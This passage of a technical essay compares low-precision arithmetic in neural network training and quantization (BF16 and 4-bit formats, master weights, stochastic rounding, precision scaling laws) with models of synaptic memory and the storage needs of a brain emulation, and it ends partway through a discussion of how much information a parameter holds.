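Among 10,000 synapses of the same sign whose strengths are lognormal, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm, the strongest is about 47. A 4-bit format with 16 evenly spaced values from 0 to 47 has a step of 3.1. About two thirds of the synapses then round to zero, and these account for about 29% of the total strength.

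If the 16 values instead run from 0.02 to 47, each 1.67 times the one before, almost no synapse is off by more than about 30%. The typical absolute error is about half as large as with even spacing, which is equivalent to adding roughly one bit. Clipping the strongest synapses would reduce this advantage but not eliminate it. Floating-point formats provide part of the same benefit.

The voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain emulation pose the same calibration problem as activations. The emulation's builders would have to choose ranges from recordings, and recordings of a person at rest might not include the values that occur under stress or during a seizure. A range too narrow for those values would clip them, but a wider range with the same number of bits would leave fewer levels for ordinary activity.

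## Does learning need more precision than running a trained network?

Learning needs more precision than running a trained network, mainly in the number that stores each weight. Training changes a weight through many tiny corrections, and if the weight is stored too coarsely, rounding usually erases one correction after another, so they don't add up. The multiplications can be rounded much more coarsely. NVIDIA has trained language models with hundreds of billions of parameters mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, using a method that keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Models of memory in synapses face a similar problem, and the most successful ones give each synapse hidden variables in addition to its strength.

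### Why small updates vanish

In each training step, the forward pass computes the network's output. The backward pass then computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases. Finally, the optimizer adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

BF16 numbers just above 1 are 2^−7 ≈ 0.0078 apart. If a weight is 1 and the update is 0.001, the exact result, 1.001, rounds back to 1. A thousand such updates should raise the weight to 2, but rounding removes each one. The same happens to any update smaller than half the gap to the next representable value.

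The problem gets worse toward the end of training, when engineers lower the learning rate. NVIDIA lowered it from 2.5 × 10^−4 to 2.5 × 10^−6 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and updates from Adam-type optimizers are usually no larger than about the learning rate. For a weight of 0.01, half the gap between neighboring BF16 values is 3 × 10^−5, and rounding erases updates smaller than that. An early update of 2.5 × 10^−4 would still change the weight, but the last updates would be lost.

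In *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*, Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they used 16-bit numbers throughout, its accuracy was 16% lower on the training data and 7% lower on new data than with 32-bit training. In several networks, storing only the weights in 32 bits and everything else in 16 was enough to match 32-bit training. They also proved for a simplified class of models that a lower learning rate makes 16-bit training stall further from the best weights, the reverse of its usual effect.

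One remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with a higher probability for the closer value. It rounds 1.001 up to 1.0078 with probability 0.001 / 0.0078 = 0.128 and down to 1 otherwise, so the average result is exactly 1.001. After a thousand updates, the weight is 2 on average and typically off by about 0.08. Zamirai and colleagues matched 32-bit training in five of seven applications this way, and in the other two with a second remedy, Kahan summation. It keeps the part that rounding cuts off in another 16-bit number and adds it back at the next update. The two 16-bit numbers take as much memory as one 32-bit master weight, so Kahan summation saves on arithmetic hardware but not on memory for the weights.

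### The training loop of a binary network

The gap between using a weight and updating it is widest in a binary network. Courbariaux and colleagues trained theirs as follows:

1. Replace each master weight w with its sign, +1 or −1.
2. Run the forward pass with the signs.
3. Run the backward pass with the signs, which gives a gradient g for each binary weight.
4. Subtract the learning rate times g from the master weight.
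5. Clip the master weight to the range from −1 to 1.

The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so a small change in w almost never changes the output, and the true gradient for w is zero. The fourth step therefore uses the straight-through estimator, which applies the binary weight's gradient to the master weight as if the weight had not been rounded.

Suppose a master weight is 0.05 and each update subtracts 0.02. The master weight goes to 0.03, then 0.01, then −0.01, so the third update flips the binary weight from +1 to −1. Without a master weight, the program would subtract 0.02 from 1, get 0.98, and round it back to 1 every time. The clipping keeps a master weight from drifting so far from zero that later updates could hardly ever bring it back.

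### Master weights as inertia

Helwegen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) argue in *Latent Weights Do Not Exist* that the sign of the master weight is the network's actual weight, and that its size is inertia, which determines how much contrary evidence it takes to flip the sign. They reject the intuitive view that the master weight is the true weight and the binary one is an approximation.

Helwegen and colleagues support this with a test in which they put the master weights back into a trained binary network. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, even after they readjusted the network's normalization to suit the master weights. It should have improved if the binary weights were approximations of the master weights. They also proved that, without clipping and with the simplest straight-through estimator, multiplying both the learning rate and the initial master weights by the same number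 gives the same binary weights at every step of training. The size of a master weight therefore matters only relative to the size of the updates.

They then built an optimizer, Bop, that has no master weights. For each binary weight it keeps a running average of the gradients,

m ← (1 − γ)m + γg,

and flips the weight when the average is above a threshold and indicates that a flip would reduce the error. On CIFAR-10, Bop reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for a carefully tuned network with master weights. *A Bop and Beyond* (2021) develops another optimizer from the same idea.

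Bop still stores one high-precision number per weight, though standard methods with master weights need two or three. In the CIFAR-10 test, γ started at 10^−4, so the average covered roughly the last 10,000 steps. If Bop stored that average in BF16 with ordinary rounding, a new gradient would change it only if the two differed by at least 20 to 40 times the average's size. Viewing master weights as inertia changes what the high-precision number means, but the network still needs it to learn.

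### Training in 16, 8 and 4 bits

Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015) that small image classifiers could learn with 16-bit numbers throughout, including the stored weights. The harder cases needed stochastic rounding. A network that scans images of handwritten digits failed to learn with ordinary rounding, but with stochastic rounding its error was 0.83%, close to the 0.77% of 32-bit training. By 2024, DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the training of its large model DeepSeek-V3.

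NVIDIA has since gone down to 4 bits. It trained Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, on 25 trillion tokens and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion, on 20 trillion, both mostly in NVFP4. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists the format of each part:

| Part of the network | Format in training | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Most linear layers | NVFP4 | speed |
| Final 15% of the network | BF16 | stability |
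| Linear layers around attention | BF16 | accuracy of the few attention layers |
| Layers that compress and expand the experts' data | BF16 | almost no cost in time |
| Layers that predict several tokens ahead | BF16 | preserves that ability |
| Output of the layers that carry a running state | MXFP8 | too many values became zero in NVFP4 |
| Embeddings | BF16 | none given |

This list covers only the layers. In the method's original description, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, the master weights, the weight gradients and the optimizer's own variables are all 32-bit. An Adam-type optimizer keeps two variables per weight, so together with the master weight, training stores 96 bits per weight from one step to the next. That is about 21 times the 4.5 bits per weight of the NVFP4 version used in the multiplications.

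In its 4-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA also rounds gradients stochastically, because rounding to the nearest value pushes too many of them in the same direction. It rounds weights and activations to the nearest value, because stochastic rounding would only add noise there. The forward and backward passes read each table of weights in different directions, so ordinary groups of 16 would give the same weight two different rounded values, and the gradient would belong to a slightly different network from the one that produced the output. NVIDIA therefore groups weights in blocks of 16 by 16. Its 12-billion-parameter test model learned less well when any of these measures was missing.

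### How large is the loss from 4-bit training?

How much worse 4-bit training appears depends on how NVIDIA measured it. For Ultra, NVIDIA copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched all of the copies' arithmetic to BF16 and trained them on another 74 billion tokens. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the 4-bit model's training loss (its average prediction error) was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies.

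| Copy made after | Gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

The last figure is less encouraging than it looks because training became unstable around 16 trillion tokens. The losses of both versions rose and moved closer together.

This method measures the harm 4-bit arithmetic does at a given point in training. It may miss harm that built up earlier, since the BF16 copies start from weights that 4-bit training produced. NVIDIA defends the method by citing earlier work in which a switch to BF16 recovered most of the loss. The 12-billion-parameter model allows a stricter comparison, because NVIDIA trained a separate 8-bit version on the same 10 trillion tokens. The gap between the two stayed below 1% for most of training and ended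 slightly above 1.5%. Scores on most tests were similar, but the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% on programming, compared with 59.5% for the 8-bit model, a difference NVIDIA suspects is partly noise.

Rounding also erased small numbers during the large runs. Ultra's training first broke down after about 8 trillion tokens. To save time, NVIDIA had started adding up the gradients of the output layer in BF16 instead of FP32. Two additional predictors, which look further ahead in the text, shared this layer, and each counted for only 5% as much as the main one. BF16 has only 7 mantissa bits, so their contributions essentially disappeared in the sums. Going back to an earlier copy of the network and to FP32 sums fixed the problem. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second breakdown, at 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 didn't stop it, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause. Lowering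 the learning rate early helped, and NVIDIA ended training at 20 trillion tokens.

By the end of Super's training, 7% of its parameters had a gradient of exactly zero. In tests on a smaller model, training in the 4-bit format NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 training on the same text, and switching back to BF16 removed the excess. Many gradients in the BF16 model were smaller than 10^−12, and NVFP4 rounded gradients that small to zero. Some of the zeros arose because the weights in a block share one scale factor, and some blocks contained both large and very small values.

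It is unclear how much these zeros harm the model. When NVIDIA switched Super to 8-bit arithmetic late in training, the loss improved but the test scores didn't. Gradients that small may carry little useful information.

### Losing what a network has just learned

Rounding can also erase learning after training has ended. A ternary model's developers usually publish a version with BF16 master weights, which others can fine-tune (train further on a new task) and then export to ternary values. A ternary weight is nonzero when its master weight exceeds, in magnitude, half the average magnitude in its table or row. Suppose this threshold is 0.2345, which lies between the neighbouring BF16 values 0.2344 and 0.2354. If fine-tuning in 32 bits moves a master weight from 0.2344 to 0.2347, its ternary value changes from 0 to 1. But if the export software first converts the master weight to BF16, it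 rounds back to 0.2344, and the ternary value returns to 0.

Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned three ternary models on school mathematics at low learning rates, then saved them using the methods documented by the models' developers. They calculated a strict score, which counts only answers in the required format, and a looser one, which accepts the last number in the text as the answer.

| Model | Strict score before saving (%) | Strict score after saving (%) | Change in looser score (points) |
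|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-E-1B | 58.8 | 0.8 | −11.7 |
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 58.4 | 30.9 | +7.6 |
| BitCPM-0.5B | 36.1 | 0.4 | −23.1 |

In Falcon-E, the conversion to BF16 alone reversed 96% of the changes from zero to a nonzero value. Much of the drop in the strict score occurred because the model stopped following the answer format, so the export didn't erase everything it had learned. The effect depended heavily on the learning rate. At twice the learning rate, the exported model scored 6 points higher than the original. At the rate its developers recommend, 160 times higher, the export made no detectable difference. Writing the ternary values without the BF16 step avoided the loss.

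BF16 master weights caused even more extreme losses when Sahai and colleagues used them during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed 12.9 million of BitNet's 2.08 billion ternary weights with 32-bit master weights, but none with BF16 master weights and ordinary rounding. The strict score still rose by 56 points with BF16, almost as much as with 32 bits, because the model learned the answer format through its scale factors or other parts outside the ternary weights. The looser score rose by only 5 points, which may have been chance. A large gain on a test therefore doesn't prove that the main weights are still changing.

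### Why two-state synapses forget quickly

Brains have to keep old memories while storing new ones. The simplest model of this has N synapses, each either weak or strong, and a stream of unrelated memories. Each memory assigns every synapse a random state, and the synapse switches to that state with probability q. This works like stochastic rounding to 1 bit, which replaces small changes with occasional full steps.

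The trace of a memory is the extent to which the synapses match its pattern better than chance. Divided by the typical size of chance matches, its strength after t further memories is

signal-to-noise ratio = √N × q × (1 − q)^t.

The memory counts as lost when this ratio falls below 1. With q = 0.1 and 10,000 synapses, the ratio starts at 10 and the memory lasts for 22 more memories. With a million synapses, the ratio starts at 100 and the memory lasts for 44. Lifetime grows with the logarithm of N, so here a hundred times as many synapses doubles it.

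Making two-state synapses less changeable extends memory lifetime up to a point, but it also slows learning. Lifetime is longest when q is about 2.7/√N, where it reaches about √N/2.7, or 370 memories for a million synapses. At that q, the ratio starts at only 2.7, so even a new memory is barely detectable.

More levels of strength also help a synapse retain old memories. When new memories push its strength up and down at random, the synapse takes roughly n² steps to cross n levels. If pushes in one direction are even slightly more common, it drifts to the end of its range in closer to n steps.

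If synaptic strength has no limit, the ratio is √(N/t), and a million synapses can retain a memory after storing a million more. By then, though, the strengths typically range from about −3,000 to 3,000 steps, so each takes about 12 bits to store. The master weights in a binary network also add up many small changes, and they are stored much more precisely than the network needs to compute its output.

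### Synapses with hidden states

A synapse can hold a memory for longer, without a more precise strength, if it has hidden states that affect how it changes. *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories* (Fusi, Drew and Abbott, 2005) models a synapse with two strengths, each with a series of hidden levels. An event that favours the current strength may move the synapse one level deeper. An event that favours the other strength may flip it, but the probability of a flip roughly halves with each level. A synapse whose current strength is repeatedly favoured therefore becomes hard to change, with an inertia much like that of a master weight.

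At any time, some synapses are easy to change and others are stable. New memories start strong and then fade roughly as a power of time, which is much slower in the long run than exponential decay. Memory lifetime still grows only as about √N, as in the best two-state model, but a new memory is far stronger than in that model.

Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *A Memory Frontier for Complex Synapses*, proved that for any synapse with M internal states, the signal-to-noise ratio can't start above √N and its total over time can't exceed √N × (M − 1). Together these limits imply a maximum memory lifetime of about √N × (M − 1)/2.7. For two states this gives the 370 memories of the earlier example, and for ten states about 3,300.

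*Computational Principles of Synaptic Memory Consolidation* (Benna and Fusi, 2016) describes a model synapse that retains memories almost as long as an unlimited synapse would. The model resembles a row of beakers connected by tubes, with the water level in the first beaker representing the synapse's strength. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and each tube lets through half as much water as the one before, so every step along the row is about four times slower. A new memory changes the level in the first beaker, and the change gradually spreads to the slower ones. When later memories disturb the first level, water flowing back from the other beakers partly restores it.

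In this model, the memory fades as 1/√t and its lifetime grows almost in proportion to N. Ten steps along the row slow the process by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. Each variable needs only a limited number of levels. The model doesn't violate Lahiri and Ganguli's limit, because M is the number of combinations of levels, and ten variables with ten levels each have 10 billion combinations.

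| Type of synapse | Initial signal-to-noise ratio | How the memory fades | Lifetime grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, fixed q | q√N | exponentially | log N |
| Two states, best q for each N | about 2.7 | exponentially | √N |
| Cascade of hidden levels | somewhat below √N | roughly as a power of time | about √N |
| Chain of hidden variables | somewhat below √N | as 1/√t | almost N |
| Unlimited strength | √N | as 1/√t | N |

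These calculations assume that each memory occurs once, that memories are unrelated, and that an ideal observer can read every synapse. Real memories overlap, and brains reactivate some of them, so the calculated lifetimes are not predictions of how long people's memories last. The case for hidden variables is stronger than the case for any of these numbers. Changes in real synapses stabilize over hours, which fits models with hidden variables, but we still don't know how many variables a real synapse has.

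### An emulation that keeps learning

An emulation could run with fixed synaptic weights, as a trained network does. It might hold a conversation using the rapid changes in its voltages and synapses, but it would form no lasting memories, which would be enough for some purposes. An emulation meant to go on living as a particular person would also need rules for changing its synapses, and whatever hidden variables those rules depend on.

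For task matching, the designers can choose any learning method that works, including one that uses 32-bit master weights, but a functional emulation has to start with the original brain's hidden variables, or at least good estimates of them. Two synapses can have the same strength even though one is about to weaken and the other would keep its strength through years of new experience. If a scan records only strengths, the emulation might respond like the original on its first day but later forget things the original would have remembered.

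The extra memory could be considerable. If each synapse had ten variables of 4 bits each, 10^15 synapses would take 5 petabytes, ten times as much as their strengths alone. The increase would be much smaller if the hidden variables are few, or are the same for all synapses of a given type and age.

Slow variables also bring back the problem of vanishing updates. Suppose one of them changes over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and the program updates it every second. Each update is at most about one 2.6-millionth of the variable's range, so ordinary rounding would need at least 21 bits to register it. Stochastic rounding might need far fewer bits, but it would add some noise. The program could also add up the changes and apply the total once a day. The largest daily totals would be about a thirtieth of the range, which 4 or 5 bits could register. The running total would need more bits,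 but if many synapses changed only rarely, the program could keep totals only for those currently changing.

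## How many more parameters make up for fewer bits?

A network with 4-bit weights and activations needs between 1.4 and 5 times as many parameters as a 16-bit network to predict text equally well, depending mostly on how it is trained. A network with 1-bit weights and 16-bit activations needs about 3 times as many. These estimates come from scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and training data.

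The usual starting point is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

L is the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the constants A, B, E, α and β to the results of many training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of training text grows. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited training text, because text is not fully predictable.

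### Effective parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added bit-width to this formula. Their idea is that a network with coarse numbers performs like a smaller network with precise ones, so they replaced N with an effective parameter count:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_c/γ_c)).

The three factors are for the weights, the activations and the attention cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. P is the number of bits per value in each part, and γ measures how many bits that part needs. With plenty of bits, every factor is close to 1, so N_eff is close to N.

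To fit the constants, Kumar and colleagues trained 465 language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They rounded the three parts to between 3 and 12 bits, separately and together, and trained 16-bit models for comparison. Multiplying the factors assumes that the three kinds of rounding harm the model independently. This seems roughly right, because constants fitted to runs with one rounded part predicted the runs with several rounded parts about as well as constants fitted to those runs directly. A version of the formula in which coarse numbers also shrink the effective amount of data works about as well. It explained 84% of the variation in loss on runs held back from the fitting, compared with 82% for the original formula.

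The printed formula leaves out one detail. The actual fits have an offset n in each exponent, so a factor is really 1 − e^(n − P/γ). The constants are γ = 2.67 and n = 0.30 for weights, 2.21 and 1.41 for activations, and 0.96 and 2.42 for the cache. They give these values when all three parts have the same bit-width:

| Bits | Weights | Activations | Cache | N_eff / N | N_eff / N per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
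| 4 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.102 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.106 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.103 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.062 |

At 4 bits, a network would need about five times as many parameters to make up for the rounding, mostly because of the damage from rounding the activations. Rounding the activations did more damage than rounding the weights partly because the activations had one scale factor for a whole table, while the weights had one per channel. But it still did more damage when both had equally fine scales.

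For a model with 220 million parameters and 13 billion training tokens, the fitted law predicts a 16-bit loss of 0.31 + 0.17 + 2.76, or about 3.25. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits raises this to 3.31. Rounding everything to 4 bits raises it to 3.64, which raises the perplexity from 26 to 38.

In larger models, the same drop in effective parameters raises the loss much less, because the first term is already small. For 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the predicted loss with these constants is 1.8% higher for a 4-bit model than for an 8-bit one. NVIDIA measured a gap of slightly more than 1.5% in its experiment of that size. The close match is partly luck, since the constants depend on the training text and the network's design, and NVIDIA used finer scale factors and kept some layers in 16 bits. Still, the comparison shows that a gap of 1 or 2% in the loss could correspond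 to losing three quarters of the effective parameters.

### Which bit-width is cheapest?

Kumar and colleagues assume that the cost of training is proportional to N × D × P, so that an operation on 8-bit numbers costs half as much as one on 16-bit numbers. Suppose we fix N × P at some value M. The budget then fixes D as well, and the effective parameter count is

N_eff = M × f(P) / P,

where f(P) is the product of the three factors. The loss now depends on the bit-width only through f(P)/P, so the best bit-width is the one that maximizes this ratio, whatever the budget. The same reasoning applies to the cost of running a finished network, which is roughly proportional to N × P, and to the memory for its weights, which is exactly N × P if P counts only the weights' bits.

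How many parts of the network are rounded turns out to matter a great deal. Ignore the offsets for now, let k parts have the same γ, and write x for P/γ. The quantity to maximize is

(1 − e^(−x))^k / x.

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives k × e^(−x) / (1 − e^(−x)) = 1/x, which simplifies to

kx = e^x − 1.

- If only the weights are rounded (k = 1), no positive x solves the equation, because e^x − 1 is always larger than x. The ratio keeps rising as x falls, so fewer bits always win.
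- With two rounded parts, the best x is about 1.26.
- With three, it is about 1.90.

The difference arises at very low precision, where 1 − e^(−x) is close to x. Halving the bits of one part then halves the effective parameters, but the memory saved allows twice as many parameters, which restores the effective count. Halving the bits of three parts at once cuts the effective parameters to an eighth, while the saving still allows only twice as many parameters.

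With the average γ of 1.95, this simplified version puts the optimum at 1.90 × 1.95 = 3.7 bits, whereas Kumar and colleagues report 7 to 8 bits. The difference comes from the offsets. With them, f(P)/P peaks at 7.0 bits, as the last column of the table suggests. For weights alone, the offset makes the weight factor reach zero at 0.8 bits instead of at 0, and the best bit-width is about 2.7. The conclusion that fewer bits are always better therefore depends on leaving out the offset. The experiments don't establish whether that is justified, because they didn't go below 3 bits.

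Kumar and colleagues also tested directly which precision is best by training models with 220 million to 1.6 billion parameters in floating-point formats from 4 to 32 bits, all with the same nominal training compute. The loss was lowest near 7 to 8 bits. However, they rounded numbers only in the forward pass. Actually reducing training compute would require rounding in the backward pass too, which could further harm performance.

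All of this assumes designers can choose N freely. If N is fixed and only the data and the bit-width can vary, the best bit-width rises with the logarithm of the budget. Extra text improves the model less and less, so it becomes worthwhile to use some of the budget to make each parameter more precise.

### Rounding a network that has seen a lot of text

Rounding after training follows a different formula. Kumar and colleagues rounded the weights of their 16-bit models with GPTQ and fitted the increase in loss as

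δ = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59),

again leaving out an offset. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by about 5.4. Ten times as many parameters cut it by more than half, and ten times as much training text multiplies it by 3.2, which is about as bad as removing another 0.7 bits.

Beyond some amount of text, further training makes the rounded model worse even though the original keeps improving. Kumar and colleagues saw this in their smallest models at low bit-widths. At 8 bits, the effect would appear only after training on an unrealistic amount of text, but for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, they expect it to be noticeable at around 5 bits and dominant below that. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model stores more information in its weights as it learns, so the same disturbance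 destroys more of it. AWQ and plain rounding gave the same pattern as GPTQ.

This is hard to reconcile with *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, where the damage to a small model hardly depended on the amount of training text, even at a similar number of tokens per parameter. The learning rate and how it falls during training may explain some of the difference, although Kumar and colleagues found the same trend with two different schedules.

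### A better training method moves the optimum

Later work soon replaced the optimum of 7 to 8 bits. In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 30 to 800 million parameters, using as few as 1 bit for both weights and activations. Their method rotates both with a Hadamard transform and chooses the scale that minimizes the squared error for normally distributed values. In the backward pass, it ignores the gradients of values with especially large rounding errors, because those gradients are the least reliable.

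Instead of assuming an exponential curve, they fitted a separate multiplier for each bit-width:

| Bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N_eff / N | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| N_eff / N per bit | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The 1.02 is presumably noise. A 4-bit network now needs only 1.4 times as many parameters instead of five times, and 4 bits is the best choice for a given amount of computing resources used to run the network. The table skips 5, 6 and 7 bits. A 5-bit network would beat the 4-bit one if its multiplier were above 0.875. That is quite possible, but current chips don't multiply 5-bit numbers directly.

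This optimum applies only to running the network, since the backward pass still used 16-bit arithmetic. In practice, an 800-million-parameter model processed text only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, less than the fourfold speedup the N × P formula implies. When Panferov and colleagues rounded only the weights, the optimum fell to 2 bits, which is consistent with the argument about k.

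### Weights alone

Only the weights matter for memory, and several studies agree that their optimal precision is below 4 bits. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoQ*, compared five bit-widths in models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, using the rounding rule that worked best at each bit-width. At a given memory size, models with ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit weights were about equally accurate, and generally more accurate than 4-bit or binary models.

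The rounding rule affected the results a lot. Two bits allow four values. These can be −2, −1, 0 and 1, which include zero but only one positive value, or −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which are balanced around zero but leave it out. Balanced values worked better at 2 bits, while including zero worked slightly better at 3 and 4. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies of scaling laws conflicted partly because they used poor rounding rules at low bit-widths.

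They also found that a fixed training budget works best when about 90% of it goes to training at full precision and only the last 10% to training with rounded weights. This did better than rounding from the start, so the poor scores of the converted ternary models that Ma and colleagues tested may be due to how those models were converted rather than to conversion itself. During the last 10%, weights being trained for 3 or 4 bits changed by 10 to 20%, which suggests that training at 3 bits and above mostly repairs the existing network. Weights being trained for 2 bits or fewer changed by about 40%, and the network's internal representations changed drastically, so training at this precision partly builds a new network.

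Maskey and colleagues go further and recommend the lowest bit-width at which training is stable. They fitted Kumar and colleagues' formula for weights, without an offset, to models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters, and found γ = 3.32 with their best format. Under their law, the fewest possible bits are best, but this would be true for any γ when k = 1 and there is no offset, so the fit is not independent evidence for that conclusion.

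The comparison of three models with equal memory is stronger evidence. According to the fit, 31 billion weights at 1.25 bits are equivalent to 9.7 billion precise weights, 12 billion at 4.25 bits to 8.7 billion, and 4 billion at 16 bits to 4.0 billion. The test results match this well. The 16-bit model did far worse than the other two, and the 1.25-bit model did only slightly better than the 4.25-bit one.

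The fits imply the following numbers of parameters for each parameter of a 16-bit network. Except at 16 bits, the bit-widths in the last column are 0.25 higher than those in the first because they include the scale factors.

| Bits | Weights, activations and cache (Kumar and colleagues) | Weights and activations (Panferov and colleagues) | Weights only (Maskey and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | 50 | 3.2 |
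| 2 | not tested | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | training often failed | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The columns come from different training methods and texts, so small differences between them mean little. But the gap between 50 and 3.2 at 1 bit is too large to dismiss, and it fits other evidence that coarse rounding does more harm to activations than to weights.

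### Does more text help a low-bit network?

In Kumar and colleagues' law, training in low precision only shrinks N, so more text always helps, though a network with a fixed budget should have more parameters and less text as its bit-width falls. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), from researchers at Tencent and several universities, disagrees. They trained 366 models with floating-point formats and found that Kumar and colleagues' formula fitted poorly, especially for a 3-bit format with one exponent bit and one mantissa bit. Their own law adds a fourth term to the original three:

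(D^β / N^α) × log2 G / (c × (X + 0.5)^δ × (M + 0.5)^ν).

X and M are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, G is the number of values that share a scale, and c, δ and ν are fitted constants. The term grows with D, so every low-precision network has a critical amount of text beyond which further training makes it worse. For a network with a billion parameters, the estimated critical amount is 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4.

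The last figure may be too pessimistic. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model stayed close to its 8-bit counterpart through 10 trillion tokens. But its larger size, smaller groups and 16-bit layers would all delay the critical point, so the experiment doesn't refute the law. Spectra 1.1, the follow-up to Spectra, found that ternary models gain more from extra text than from extra parameters, which is some evidence against the law.

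According to the floating-point law, the most compute-efficient bit-width for training is between 4 and 8, and it rises slowly as total compute increases. This range may be too low, because the researchers kept the forward-pass activations in BF16, while their formula for compute counts every multiplication as if both numbers were in low precision.

The best bit-width therefore depends on what one wants to save:

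| What is limited | What the study rounded | Best bit-width | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | weights | 1.58 to 3, about equal | Liu and colleagues |
| Memory for weights | weights | 2 | Panferov and colleagues |
| Memory for weights | weights | 1 | Maskey and colleagues |
| Cost of running the network | weights and activations | 4 | Panferov and colleagues |
| Cost of training | weights, activations and cache | 7 to 8 | Kumar and colleagues |
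| Cost of training | weights and some activations | 4 to 8 | *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* |

### A brain's synapse count is fixed

Every optimum in this table depends on designers being able to use the saved bits for more parameters, but the builders of a functional emulation can't add parameters. The success of the 31-billion-parameter model with 1-bit weights therefore doesn't show that 1-bit weights would work for an emulation. By Maskey and colleagues' fit, 4 billion weights at 1.25 bits would be equivalent to only 1.3 billion precise ones.

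If the scaling laws applied to brains, an emulation with 4-bit weights would perform as if it had about 70% of its synapses, even if it could be trained with the rounded weights. When the number of connections is fixed, more bits per weight can only help, but they help very little above 8 bits.

However, the comparison with a 16-bit network may not suit the brain. Its synapses are numerous and noisy, so it may already rely on many imprecise parameters rather than fewer precise ones. A synapse uses space and energy, and a more reliable one probably uses more, so the brain may have evolved under a similar trade-off between more parameters and more bits. If a real synapse is only precise to a few bits, storing those bits loses almost nothing. Storing fewer would remove precision that the brain uses, and the success of larger 1-bit networks would be no reason to expect otherwise.

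The results on rounding after long training are mildly encouraging for emulation. A thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds and has at least 100,000 synapses for each of them. Language models are instead trained on tens to thousands of tokens per parameter. If rounding does more damage when a network has packed a lot of experience into each weight, brains should tolerate it well. But a second of experience contains much more than a token, evolution also shaped the brain's wiring, and the brain's ratio is far outside the range that Kumar and colleagues tested.

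If the goal is to match task performance, designers can make up for fewer bits by adding parameters, but each one adds operations. According to a fit by Maskey and colleagues, a network with 1-bit weights needs about 3.2 times as many FLOP per word as a 16-bit network with the same loss, but its weights take up only a quarter of the memory. Coarse weights would therefore reduce the storage a brain-equivalent system needs but raise its FLOP count.

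## How much information does a parameter or a synapse hold?

In most measurements, a parameter of a trained language model holds between 0.5 and 4 bits of learned information, even when it takes up 16 or 32 bits of memory. Synapses in one region of the rat brain come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which corresponds to 4.7 bits. This second figure measures how many sizes can be told apart, not how much information a synapse has learned, so the two aren't directly comparable.

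### Stored bits, distinguishable values and learned information

It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- **Storage bits** are the bit-width of the stored value.
- **Distinguishable values** are the values one can tell apart despite noise. If there are K of them, they amount to log2 K bits.
- **Learned information** is what the weights reveal about the training data, divided by the number of weights.

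A new network with random 16-bit weights has thousands of distinguishable values per weight but no learned information. If it trains on one short sentence, it can learn no more than that sentence contains. The number of storage bits limits the number of distinguishable values, which in turn limits the learned information, but a network can learn far less than either limit allows.

### Counting facts

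To measure learned information, one has to know how much there was to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented the facts. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, and trained language models on them. They then calculated

R = N × [log2(N₀ / e^p₁) + log2(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P,

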